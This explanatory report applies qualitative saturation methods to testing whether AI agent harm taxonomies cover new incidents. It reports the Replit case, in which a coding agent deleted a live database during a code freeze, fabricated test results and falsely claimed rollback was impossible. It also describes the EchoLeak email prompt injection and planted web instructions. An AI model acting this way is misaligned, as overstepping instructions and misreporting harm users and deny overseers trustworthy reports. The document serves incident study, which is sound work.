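# Testing whether agent harm taxonomies cover newly observed incidents

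## What is an agent harm taxonomy, and what would make one complete?

An agent harm taxonomy is a set of defined categories for the ways AI agents cause harm. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, software or accounts to reach a goal set by a user. It may edit files, send email, buy groceries or run commands on a company's servers. An agent's mistake can affect someone's data or money immediately, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. Since 2025, companies, universities and security groups have published lists of what goes wrong with agents. Engineers use these lists to decide what to test, and people who maintain incident archives can use them to label what happened. But agents keep changing, so a list written for last year's agents may lack categories for newer failures.

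The difference between ordinary AI and an agent is a matter of degree. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported failures, counts as an agent any AI system that perceives its surroundings, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward a user's goal. The failures range from a voice assistant playing music at full volume at two in the morning to a coding agent wiping a database and its backups in about nine seconds. Roughly two thirds of them (453 cases) involve low-autonomy systems, where a person takes part in every step. Other catalogues define agents differently, so two lists of "agent" harms can be based on rather different sets of systems.

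### The working vocabulary

An incident is a reported event in which an agent caused harm or nearly did. Organisations disagree about whether near harm should count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public archive built on press reports, accepts alleged harm and near harm, while the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires that harm occurred. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) distinguishes harm events, near-misses and harm issues, using the example of a self-driving car that misses a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near-miss. If the crossing is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone later.

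In a demonstration, researchers make an agent fail on purpose to show that it can. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of agent-related records, gives the example of EchoLeak, an attack on the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make the assistant send out private data without the user clicking on anything. Kumar and colleagues classify EchoLeak as demonstrated rather than realised because they found no documented harm to a customer. Much of what circulates as evidence about agents is of this kind. A real party suffered a consequence in only 184 of the registry's 487 records.

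Most incidents and demonstrations reach the public as prose, in a news story or a security notice. A trajectory is a more detailed, step-by-step record of what an agent read, wrote and did during one task, and it can contain steps that no reporter mentions.

Coders (the people, or sometimes the models, who assign cases to categories) need a codebook as well as a list of category names. A codebook gives written definitions and rules for settling doubtful cases. Hoffmann and Frase's rules for the AI Incident Database, for example, count even scraped skin as physical injury. Without that rule, two coders might well disagree over a grazed knee, and their disagreement could look like a fault in the list of categories. Many schemes also keep a residual category, usually named "other", for cases that fit nowhere else. Hoffmann and Frase include one because they expect new types of harm to keep emerging.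 Such a category can grow large; Kumar and colleagues sort events into eight families by how each began, and 113 of their records are in the family named "other".

### One deletion, sorted five ways

Schemes differ first in what they classify. A consequence category describes the harm that resulted, such as financial loss, while a mechanism category describes how the harm came about, such as through a poisoned memory. Wang and colleagues instead classify breakdowns between an agent and the people who use or meet it. One well-known case shows how much these approaches differ.

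In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent from the software firm Replit during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent reportedly deleted the live production database, which held real data, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It also fabricated test results and data, and delayed the recovery by falsely stating that a rollback was impossible. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, quoted the agent calling the event a "catastrophic failure on my part" and reported that Replit's chief executive had responded.

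The harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies the consequences of an incident. Hoffmann and Frase divide them into tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify (injury, financial loss, damage to property), and intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of privacy. The database entry for the Replit deletion has no CSET label, so any classification has to rely on the definitions. Financial loss is the most likely category if the missing data cost SaaStr money, though the entry gives no sum. Property damage is arguable, because a database is hardly a material thing but CSET's rules count infrastructure that has become less effective. The distrust that followed would count as intangible harm. None of these labels records the freeze, the forbidden commands or the false statement about the rollback. CSET covers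 how harms come about in a separate report, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is broader. Its domain taxonomy sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. The AI Incident Database uses an automated classifier to apply an earlier version with 23 subdomains. The classifier put the Replit deletion in subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", and marked it as unintentional. Under the definitions on the database's site, a coder could also defend 7.1 (systems that act against their users' goals), 3.1 (false or misleading information) or 5.2 (loss of human control over decisions). The 7.3 label does not record that the agent overrode an instruction or that it fabricated data.

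The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications comes from a community of software security specialists and lists ten mechanisms, coded ASI01 to ASI10. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) launched it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, where they gave the "Replit meltdown" as their example of ASI10, "Rogue Agents", a category they associate with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. This is close to the opposite of the MIT label, which attributes the failure to a lack of robustness, and the public reports do not settle which is right. ASI02, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", could also apply. Kumar and colleagues wrote minimum evidence rules for all ten categories, and their rule for ASI02 requires only that an agent use a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its granted privileges. The incident fits that description if the agent had permission to run deletion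 commands and the freeze existed only as a natural-language instruction, but neither code indicates what SaaStr lost.

Microsoft's list dates from April 2025, three months before the deletion. The company's AI Red Team, whose staff attack its systems to find weaknesses, compiled 27 failure modes and sorted them by whether they concern safety or security and whether they are new with agents or familiar from earlier AI. One entry in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, comes close to describing the deletion. It is "excessive agency", in which an agent with too little scoping and direction takes actions beyond what people expect of it. In their example, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. This only partly resembles the Replit incident, because Lemkin had reportedly given direction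 repeatedly. The list also includes two imagined database deletions under other entries. In one, an agent erases old entries to make space for new ones, which Bryan and colleagues classify as putting a goal ahead of user safety. In the other, a user says "get rid of it" about a single record and the agent deletes the whole table, which they classify as misinterpreting instructions. Because the same damage can result from three different mechanisms, a coder who matches on the word "database" will misclassify incidents.

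Wang and colleagues' taxonomy perhaps fits the deletion best. They place it under "insufficient control", where users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent, and more specifically among cases in which an agent did not follow rules that people had set before it ran. This label covers the breach of the freeze but not the size of the loss or why the agent ran the commands. Wang and colleagues allow several labels for each incident, so a coder may add others.

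### Complete with respect to what

All five schemes can classify the Replit deletion, but none captures every aspect of it. Whether that makes them incomplete depends on what unit a scheme classifies, which cases it is meant to cover, and how detailed its categories are.

Whether a taxonomy is complete depends partly on what it classifies. Wang and colleagues point out that errors, harms, risks and functional failures are not interchangeable. CSET's framework classifies harms, so the lack of a category for ignored instructions is not a gap, because an ignored instruction is not a harm. A list of harms would have a gap if it had no category for destroyed data.

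Scope is different because authors choose it. Bryan and colleagues left out failures that agents inherit from the underlying model, unless acting as an agent adds something to them. They also state that their list is not exhaustive, and Microsoft called it a first iteration when announcing it. The severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates single incidents, so it does not capture diffuse harms, such as the displacement of workers, that build up over many events. These limits are not defects in themselves, but they become a problem if the people who maintain a list can change them afterwards, because they could then avoid finding any gap by declaring cases that don't fit out of scope.

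Claims of completeness are most often empty because the categories lack detail. A list with the single category "something went wrong" covers every possible incident, and so does a longer list that includes "other". Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether incident categories can be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive without being too coarse to be informative. The MIT subdomain that includes the Replit deletion, for example, is defined broadly enough to cover any AI system that fails to perform reliably under varying conditions. The AI Incident Database's page on the scheme shows 253 of 988 classified incidents there, about a quarter. A finer list is more likely to leave some incidents without a category, but users learn more when an incident does fit. Two schemes with the same coverage score may therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

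Taxonomies also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy organised by technical method and designed before the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other", although nothing in the taxonomy was wrong when it was written.

### What can happen to a new case, and what to do about it

A new case may fit an existing category, as the Replit deletion fits "insufficient control", and it may well fit more than one. Of the 451 records that Kumar and colleagues consider within OWASP's scope, 350 carry at least two codes, which is fine unless the codebook requires a single label.

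A case may also fit a category only partly, as with "excessive agency". The result depends most on the coder in these cases. A generous coder will read "insufficient direction" loosely and record a fit, while a strict one will record a gap, and both can cite the same sentence of the definition.

Some cases fit none of a taxonomy's existing categories. A case that fits only the residual category counts as one of these, even if it was recorded as classified. The share of new cases that fit no existing category is the new-category rate, which most tests of completeness are designed to measure.

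Finally, a case may be out of scope. Hoffmann and Frase describe a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017. Staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check, so the train's AI had no part in the crash and the event is not an AI harm. Kumar and colleagues likewise mark 36 of their records as outside the scope of OWASP's list. Most of these are failures of perception and planning in systems that are not generative AI. The records are marked explicitly instead of left blank, which lets others check the decision.

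When a case fits a taxonomy badly or not at all, the maintainers can repair the taxonomy in four ways. One is to add categories. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven. MIT's severity scale started from ten categories based on CSET's and added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

The other repairs are less visible. Wang and colleagues used all of them while building their codebook, which took more than sixteen rounds to settle. They split one category because in some of its incidents the user saw the failure but had no chance to stop it, while in others the user tried to stop the agent and failed. They merged the cases in which people could not tell what an agent had access to into "boundary violation", because in both groups the agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated. When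 incidents fell between two categories, they redefined the categories.

A taxonomy reaches saturation when further cases stop producing new categories. Because the new-category rate rises only when categories are added, a taxonomy can reach that point while its maintainers are still stretching old definitions to fit new cases. Sidhu and colleagues warn that continual revision also breaks comparability over time. If a category's definition changed in March, a rise in its count in April may be an artefact unless someone recodes the older cases.

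### Who needs the answer

Designers of safety tests need a complete taxonomy because any gap in the taxonomy becomes a gap in their tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their catalogue with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 agent test cases that all involve an attacker planting instructions in material the agent reads. The catalogue contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. The Replit deletion is a failure of this kind, and an agent could pass all 1,054 cases and still delete a database during a code freeze.

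People who maintain incident databases have trouble comparing incidents. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same event differently, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the full collection. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) interviewed safety practitioners in government, industry, universities and civil society, who consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. Counting incidents by type of harm requires stable categories. Even then, counts alone can't show which harms are growing, because they also rise with press attention and the number of systems in use.

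Regulators have written harm categories into law, so a gap in the categories has legal effect. Under the EU's AI Act, the type of harm sets the deadline for reporting a serious incident: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for the rest. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of event: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nothing in the public accounts of the Replit deletion would fit any of these four categories.

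## What does saturation mean in qualitative research, and how is it judged?

Saturation is a criterion for judging when a set of categories is finished. It comes from qualitative research, which works with interviews, documents and observation more than with measurements. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the term in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). Grounded theory is their method for building a theory from the material they collect. The categories form and change as the material comes in, so the researcher needs some way to know when to stop.

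Glaser and Strauss defined saturation in terms of depth. They considered a category saturated when "no additional data are being found whereby the sociologist can develop properties" of it (quoted in Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017, *Saturation in qualitative research*). A property is a respect in which instances of a category differ. For example, the properties of a category for agents that ignore instructions might include whether the user gave the instruction before or during the task, and whether the agent acknowledged it. A tenth coding agent that ignores a prior instruction adds nothing to these properties, but Glaser and Strauss expected the researcher to seek out groups that make the data as diverse as possible before calling the category saturated.

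Glaser and Strauss called this way of choosing cases theoretical sampling. In *Theoretical sampling*, they describe an analyst who collects, codes and analyses data at the same time and uses the emerging theory to decide where to look next. The analyst can't list all the comparison groups in advance, because each is chosen to develop a particular category. In the example, the researcher would move on from coding agents to home assistants or shopping agents, where the category is more likely to fail. A saturated category was one that had held up under this kind of search. A researcher who kept studying coding agents would also find repetition, and much sooner, but it would be weaker evidence of saturation.

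### Four meanings of one word

Researchers later applied the term to other methods, and its meaning shifted. Saunders and colleagues separate four uses. Theoretical saturation is the original one. Inductive thematic saturation means that new codes (labels an analyst attaches to pieces of data) or themes have stopped appearing. In a priori thematic saturation, the researcher fixes the codes beforehand and asks whether the data contain enough examples of each. Data saturation means that new material repeats earlier material. Interviewers often judge this from what they hear, before any formal analysis.

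| Meaning | Question | Where it applies to a harm taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Do new cases still develop a category's properties? | A scheme under construction |
| Inductive thematic | Do new cases still need new codes? | A scheme under construction, and a finished scheme facing new incidents |
| A priori thematic | Does every existing code have examples? | A finished scheme |
| Data | Does new material repeat the old? | The collection of reports, before anyone classifies them |

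A priori thematic saturation can reveal empty categories in a finished scheme but not missing ones, because it starts from the categories that already exist. Every category in OWASP's list of ten could have a hundred incidents while an eleventh kind of failure had no category. A completeness test therefore has to check whether incidents require new categories, as in inductive thematic saturation, even though the scheme's authors consider it closed. Saunders and colleagues found several such mixtures of the two approaches in published research. They don't object to flexibility, but they warn that the term "saturation" will lose its usefulness if researchers apply it too broadly, so anyone who reports that a taxonomy is saturated should specify which meaning they intend.

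Data saturation is the least reliable guide. Saunders and colleagues point out that data that look alike at first may turn out, on closer analysis, to belong under different concepts. For example, an archive of database deletions like those imagined in Microsoft's list can seem repetitive to someone who has not yet separated the mechanisms behind them.

Whichever meaning a researcher chooses, stopping at saturation requires predicting what the next cases would have contained, and the only way to check that prediction is to collect more cases. Some researchers do this. Saunders and colleagues describe a study of Bahraini women with breast cancer in which the researchers found no new themes after the tenth interview, declared saturation, and then held two more interviews to make sure. Strauss, writing later with Juliet Corbin, treated saturation as a matter of degree because something new can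 always turn up.

### Hearing it all and understanding it all

A researcher can stop finding new codes long before the existing ones are well understood. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017), in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, measured this gap using 25 interviews with patients at a veterans' HIV clinic in Atlanta. They went through the interviews in order and noted where each code first appeared. More than half of the 45 codes appeared in the first interview and 91% had appeared by the ninth, while the remaining 16 interviews added four.

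Hennink and colleagues then followed nine of the codes through all 25 interviews and recorded every new dimension. The code "time", which covered things like travel and waiting, was complete by the ninth interview. "HIV stigma" kept gaining dimensions until the 24th, and "responsibility for health" was still gaining them in the last. They describe this as the difference between having "heard it all" and being able to "understand it all". Codes that came up in many interviews took no fewer interviews to understand fully than rarer ones. Concrete codes stopped gaining dimensions earlier than abstract ones. That pattern is more useful than the exact numbers, which probably don't transfer to other subjects because they come from nine codes and one fairly uniform group of patients.

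If harm categories follow the same pattern, researchers will quickly establish what "financial loss" covers, but they may name a category such as "loss of human control" long before they understand what belongs in it.

Hennink and colleagues also changed the definitions of their codes 63 times, and more than a third of those changes widened the concept. For example, "too sick" first meant a one-off illness, such as flu, that kept a patient from the clinic, and later included the cumulative exhaustion of living with HIV. They never narrowed a definition. Counting only new codes would have missed these changes, but they recorded both. They placed code saturation at the ninth interview partly because 92% of the changes to definitions had happened by then.

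### A stopping rule, step by step

Researchers often claim saturation without explaining how they judged it. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, offer a rule that needs only counting and division. It has three settings:

- The base size is the number of cases that the researcher codes first. The distinct themes in those cases form the denominator.
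- The run length is the number of consecutive cases in which the researcher then looks for new themes. The new themes in the run form the numerator.
- The new information threshold is the largest ratio that the researcher will accept as saturation. Guest and colleagues suggest either 5% or zero.

The calculation is:

new information = new themes in the run ÷ themes in the base

If the result is above the threshold, the run moves forward by one case and the researcher calculates again. Successive runs therefore overlap.

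The invented incidents below illustrate the rule on a scheme that is still being developed. The scheme allows several labels per incident and has labels for both consequences and mechanisms. The base size is four, the run length is two and the threshold is 5%.

| Incident | What the agent did | New categories | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted a live database during a freeze and denied it | Data loss, ignored instruction, false report | Base |
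| 2 | Ordered forty cartons of milk instead of four | Financial loss, misread request | Base |
| 3 | Emailed a salary list to the wrong client | Privacy breach, wrong recipient | Base |
| 4 | Promised a customer a refund that the firm does not offer | Unauthorised promise | Base (total: 8) |
| 5 | Cancelled a patient's urgent appointment | Delayed medical care | Run not yet complete |
| 6 | Overwrote a colleague's files | None | Incidents 5–6: 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5% |
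| 7 | Misread an order and bought the wrong printer | None | Incidents 6–7: 0 ÷ 8 = 0% |
| 8 | Sent a private file to the wrong client | None | Incidents 7–8: 0 ÷ 8 = 0% |
| 9 | Deleted a backup | None | Incidents 8–9: 0 ÷ 8 = 0% |
| 10 | Obeyed instructions planted in a web page and posted from the user's account | Planted instructions, impersonation | Incidents 9–10: 2 ÷ 8 = 25% |

The base contains eight categories. Incidents 5 and 6 add one more, which is 12.5% new information, so the coder continues. Incidents 6 and 7 add nothing, so the coder stops. Guest and colleagues would write this as saturation at 5⁺², meaning at the fifth incident with two more to confirm it. If the coder had continued to incident 10, the first in which the agent worked through a browser, they would have found two categories that the scheme lacked.

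The base in this example has only eight categories, so a single new one adds 12.5%. With any base of fewer than twenty categories, one new category exceeds 5%, which makes a 5% threshold no more lenient than a threshold of zero. In Guest and colleagues' own illustration, the first four interviews produced 37 themes, so one extra theme amounted to only 3%. Interviews cover many subjects, whereas an incident report usually describes one event. Maintainers could treat a month of incidents as a single case, but the result would then depend on how many incidents occurred that month.

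Health researchers still use the rule. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of aged care homes in New South Wales, the number of new codes from interviews with family carers fell from 22 in the first interview to none by the fifth.

Guest and colleagues tested the rule on three sets of interviews that analysts had already coded in full. They drew 10,000 random resamples from each set, shuffled the order of the interviews, and noted where the rule would have ended interviewing. For 40 interviews with African American men about seeking health care, a run of two and a threshold of 5% gave a median stopping point of six interviews, by which point 78% of the codes in the whole set had appeared. For 60 interviews with women in Kenya and South Africa, a more varied group, the same settings gave a stopping point of eight or nine interviews, when only 62–64% of the codes had appeared.

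Stricter settings helped, but the list of codes was still incomplete. With a run of three and a threshold of zero, a researcher following the rule would have declared saturation after a median of sixteen interviews for the Kenyan and South African data, when 76% of the known codes had appeared. That percentage doesn't account for codes that none of the 60 women raised, and estimating how many categories remain unseen requires different mathematics. Base size made almost no difference, though Guest and colleagues tried only four, five and six.

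### Can categories run out?

Some qualitative researchers think the question of saturation, which rules like this one try to answer, makes no sense for their work. In *‘Unsatisfactory Saturation’*, O'Reilly and Parker (2013) argue that saturation had a specific meaning within grounded theory and that journals now demand it of studies it was never meant for. They became interested after a peer reviewer criticized one of their conversation analysis papers for not mentioning saturation. Conversation analysis works with small amounts of naturally occurring talk and has its own standards of quality. They also note that in some studies the number of themes is potentially limitless, because every life is different. They would still use saturation for methods that it suits, provided that researchers explain how they judged it. They add that a study that falls short of saturation has not fully explored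 its subject, but that this doesn't make its findings wrong.

Braun and Clarke (2021), who developed a widely used form of thematic analysis, go further in *To saturate or not to saturate?* and reject the idea that researchers dig meanings out of data like archaeologists. In their approach, the researcher creates themes by interpreting the data. A new interpretation is always possible, so themes cannot run out, and the researcher stops when the analysis is good enough for its purpose.

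Two of their more practical criticisms apply directly to harm taxonomies. The first is that broad codes saturate easily. The second is that saturation becomes virtually inevitable when researchers turn their interview questions into themes, since everyone has answered the same questions. An incident form with a fixed menu of harms could have the same effect on a taxonomy, because people would choose from the menu and it would therefore look complete.

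Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, reply that people misuse saturation because the guidance is still incomplete, not because the idea rests on a mistaken theory of knowledge. They call for more empirical research and a clearer match between method and purpose. From existing studies, they derive minimums of nine interviews for finding most themes and 24 for understanding them. They add that researchers who can't justify their sample size are at a disadvantage when applying for grants or submitting papers. That practical concern is fair, but it doesn't bear on whether there is a fixed stock of themes to exhaust.

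Guest and colleagues concede that nobody can know what five more interviews would have added without doing them. They rely on the repeated finding that new themes become rarer as interviews accumulate, and they compare the 5% threshold to statistical significance levels, which are also conventions. Using such a threshold lets others see which convention a researcher chose and disagree with it.

Braun and Clarke concede that saturation can be coherent when researchers apply a codebook to fairly concrete data from a fairly uniform group, which resolves much of the dispute for agent harm taxonomies. A harm taxonomy with a codebook partly fits that description, since its authors want different coders to reach the same answer, so a stopping rule is reasonable for it.

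Still, Braun and Clarke are right that the categories depend on who makes them. Wang and colleagues split one of their categories by whether the user tried to stop the agent. Another team might not have drawn that distinction, and its scheme would have saturated sooner on the same incidents. A finding of "no new categories" therefore holds only for a particular codebook and level of detail. Agent incidents also clearly fail to meet one condition, that the group be uniform.

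### From interviews to incidents

Guest and colleagues assume that the questions and the kind of participant stay much the same throughout a study. In a 2006 paper, which Braun and Clarke quote, Guest and two other co-authors wrote that saturation would otherwise be "a moving target", because new questions bring new answers. Agents change in a similar way. Once developers give an agent a browser or a payment account, it can fail in ways that no earlier incident could have shown, so a long run without new kinds of failure before the change is poor evidence about what follows.

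New conditions do not always bring new categories, though. Hennink and colleagues coded sixteen interviews with patients who had dropped out of care, then nine with patients who had stayed, and the second group added one code. Research across several sites is less reassuring. Wutich and colleagues cite a study of four sites in different cultures that needed between 20 and 40 interviews per site to identify the themes the sites shared. Oddly, the more varied samples in that study needed fewer interviews than the more uniform ones, a result Wutich and colleagues want replicated. A new surface could resemble either case. Maintainers can find out by judging saturation separately for each surface, so that many familiar software-coding incidents do not hide a few unfamiliar browser incidents.

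Order also matters more for incidents than for interviews. Guest and colleagues and Hennink and colleagues shuffled their interviews to check that order had not distorted the result. This is sensible for interviews from one population, where the order is mostly an accident of scheduling. But the order of incidents reflects how the technology changed. If incident 10 in the invented table moved to the front, its two categories would join the base, and the coder would later reach zero new information without missing any category. The shuffled result would hide the scheme's failure when browser agents arrived. A test of whether a scheme can cope with change therefore has to keep the incidents in date order.

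People who maintain incident archives also have less control over their material than Glaser and Strauss did, because they mostly receive what journalists and security researchers choose to publish. An archive could go several months without a new category only because editors like deletion stories. Demonstrations can partly make up for this, because researchers can do something close to theoretical sampling by deliberately trying agents in settings where nobody has yet looked for failures.

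Incident reports also often lack detail, and a coder working from a short news story can't ask follow-up questions as an interviewer can. Wutich and colleagues warn that superficial interviewing can lead to early saturation and mislead researchers into thinking they have enough data. Brief incident reports that leave out what the agent read or which instructions it had could easily have the same effect.

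Saturation is easier to check with incidents than with interviews, because incidents keep arriving after a taxonomy's maintainers declare it saturated, and each one tests the claim. When an interview study ends, usually nobody checks whether another interview would have added anything new. For later incidents to test the claim, maintainers need to date it and specify the surfaces it covers. For example, they might report that the last forty incidents involving coding agents, up to the end of June, needed no new category. A coding-agent incident in July that did need one would then show that the category list was incomplete.

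## How is a completeness test designed and run?

A completeness test checks a finished taxonomy against held-out incidents, which were not used to build it. To measure the new-category rate, coders try to place each incident in the existing categories. Maintainers also find gaps during ordinary work, but if they adjust definitions as they go, they can't tell afterwards how often the original scheme would have failed. A test avoids this problem by leaving the taxonomy unchanged during coding.

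### When is a scheme ready to test?

The best-known rules for deciding when a taxonomy is finished come from information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computing. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) proposed that researchers build a taxonomy in rounds. In each round, they either group real objects by what they have in common or think up categories and look for objects that belong in them. They stop when the taxonomy meets a set of ending conditions.

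Eight of the conditions are objective. The researchers must have examined every object or a representative sample. The last round must not have added any categories, or merged or split any categories or objects. Every category must contain at least one object. The other three objective conditions rule out duplicates. Another five conditions require judgement about whether the taxonomy is concise, draws enough distinctions to be of interest, covers its whole domain, leaves room for additions and helps to explain the objects.

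Stopping when a round adds nothing new is a form of saturation, so its value depends on how many objects the round contained. In Nickerson and colleagues' example, a taxonomy of mobile applications, the first round covered three applications and the second covered five. Finding no new category in a round that small would be weak evidence about the next hundred applications. The rule against empty categories is also a poor fit for harm lists, which often include foreseen harms that have not happened yet.

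Meeting the formal definition of a taxonomy doesn't guarantee coverage. The definition requires each object to have exactly one characteristic in every dimension. Agent incidents often belong in several categories, but a scheme can still meet the definition if it treats each category as a separate dimension with the values "yes" and "no". An incident marked "no" in every dimension then counts as classified, even though it fits none of the categories.

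*An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed how researchers had applied the method. Of 160 articles that built a taxonomy, 123 followed Nickerson and colleagues, but only 77 reported their ending conditions clearly. Only 56 articles evaluated a taxonomy. Land and colleagues had already added a testing phase with new cases, and Mwilu and colleagues had complained that the ending conditions were hard to apply. Kundisch and colleagues added an evaluation stage after building. They recommend testing on new objects where possible, recruiting evaluators who did not help to build the taxonomy, and documenting every change. They also accept an empty category if the taxonomy's designers state that they derived it by reasoning about what could exist.

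### Freezing the scheme and fixing the scope

The first step is to save a dated copy of the categories, definitions and coding rules, and to leave it unchanged until the coders have finished. Lambros and Wilson (2026) did this in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which compared OWASP's list with public incident records. Before reading any results, they recorded hashes of the taxonomy and the incident collection. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the definitions aren't fixed in advance, a coder who meets an awkward case can widen a definition and then record the case as fitting, much as Hennink and colleagues' definitions widened during their interview study.

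A frozen codebook also has to be usable as written. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) calls for definitions clear enough to resolve disputes and a unique identifier for each category. If a definition is vague, coders will have to invent their own rules during the test, which defeats most of the purpose of freezing the codebook.

The testers then decide which incidents count. Mengesha and colleagues frame this decision as a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For coding agents, the question might be how many companies that gave agents access to live systems suffered harm from an agent's action in the first half of 2026. A completeness test needs a broad event such as "harm", because a narrower one such as "data loss" would select incidents that probably already have a category.

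Fixing the scope beforehand makes it harder to dismiss misfits as out of scope later, but even a written rule leaves some room for this. Wang and colleagues excluded 255 of 950 candidate incidents: 135 did not involve an agent, 52 involved no actual failure, and in 68 the harm did not arise in the interaction between the agent and people. The last criterion is the riskiest when testing an interaction taxonomy, because an incident that fits none of the categories may seem unrelated to interaction. People who have not seen the category list should therefore decide what is in scope.

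### Drawing the held-out incidents

There are four main ways to choose the incidents, and a low new-category rate means something different with each.

| Cases | What they can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out from the same period | Whether the scheme covers similar incidents that its authors did not read | Whether it will cope with newer agents |
| Later incidents only | Whether the scheme has gone out of date | Whether agents changed or only the reporting did |
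| Another database | Whether the scheme depends on one archive's choice of incidents | Whether a misfit is a gap or comes from a different definition of "incident" |
| Cases that look strange | That gaps exist, and what they look like | How common gaps are |

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, used a random hold-out of incidents from Microsoft's cloud. Two coders developed categories on 40% of the incidents, checked for new ones on another 20%, and measured their agreement on the remaining 40%. The three-way split is sensible because an incident that has led to a change in the scheme can't also test the revised version, which needs fresh cases. However, Chen and colleagues did several rounds of labelling and reported the best, which probably overstates how well other coders would agree on a first attempt.

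Testers should also randomly sample records that the original search did not return, because searching only for the word "agent" will miss incidents that reporters described in other terms. Wang and colleagues searched two databases for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then read a random 280 of the 2,775 records outside the search results. Of these, 23 belonged in the study, though none needed a new category. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 suitable incidents, compared with the 695 in the study.

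For a test on later incidents, the cut-off is the date when the authors stopped collecting cases. Wang and colleagues copied their databases on 17 June 2026, so an incident from July is new to their scheme even though their paper appeared in November. Of the four draws, this one comes closest to testing whether the list will cover next year's incidents, which is what maintainers most want to know. It often yields few cases at first, and a small sample leaves much more room for unseen categories.

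Incident databases can overlap little. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with only six in both. A second database can therefore supply many unfamiliar cases, but it may collect different kinds of incidents. Lambros and Wilson labelled 6,639 incidents and found that 36% fit none of their categories. They attribute this to their sources, which cover biased hiring tools and facial recognition as well as language models. Counting those incidents as gaps would produce a new-category rate that mostly reflected this mismatch of scope.

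Picking strange cases is the quickest way to find gaps, and it is close to the theoretical sampling that Glaser and Strauss recommended. Lambros and Wilson had three language models label each incident, and the incidents on which all three disagreed would be a good place to look. Testers should report these cases separately, because adding them to a random sample would inflate the rate of uncovered incidents.

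### Merging duplicate reports

News organisations often cover the same event, so a test set can count one incident several times. In the data used for *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the AI Incident Database had 3,805 reports of 815 incidents, or nearly five per incident. Duplicates can distort the new-category rate. If four of the 40 incidents in a test set fit no category, the rate is 10%. But if one incident that fits an existing category has 20 reports and the others have one each, counting reports instead of incidents gives four out of 59, or 7%. Duplicates can also undermine the hold-out, because a "new" report may describe an incident that was used to build the scheme.

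Merging requires a rule about where one incident ends and another begins. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, especially when the same failure recurs or one model harms many people in separate deployments. For a completeness test, testers can reasonably treat recurrences of one fault as a single case, since repeats add little information about missing categories. Mengesha and colleagues note that some database entries contain hundreds of instances of a harm. Testers may need to split such an entry if the instances came about in different ways.

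### Coding with "no good fit" allowed

At least two coders should then label each incident without seeing each other's answers, and they need the option of "no good fit". Without it, they will choose the nearest category and the test will find no gaps. *The CASE Framework* (2026), for example, assigns each incident one primary code from four layers, according to whether the failure arose in a single agent, between agents, in human oversight or in operations. This makes counting convenient, but a completeness test of this scheme would need "no good fit" as a fifth option.

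Many incidents fit a category only partly, so the testers need a rule for these cases before coding starts. A strict rule might require the incident report to support every element of a category's definition. Suppose 38 of 50 incidents fit fully, nine fit partly and three do not fit at all. The new-category rate is 6% if partial fits count as fits and 24% if they don't. Testers who choose between these figures after seeing them can make the scheme look nearly complete or badly incomplete. It is safer to record partial fits separately and publish both rates.

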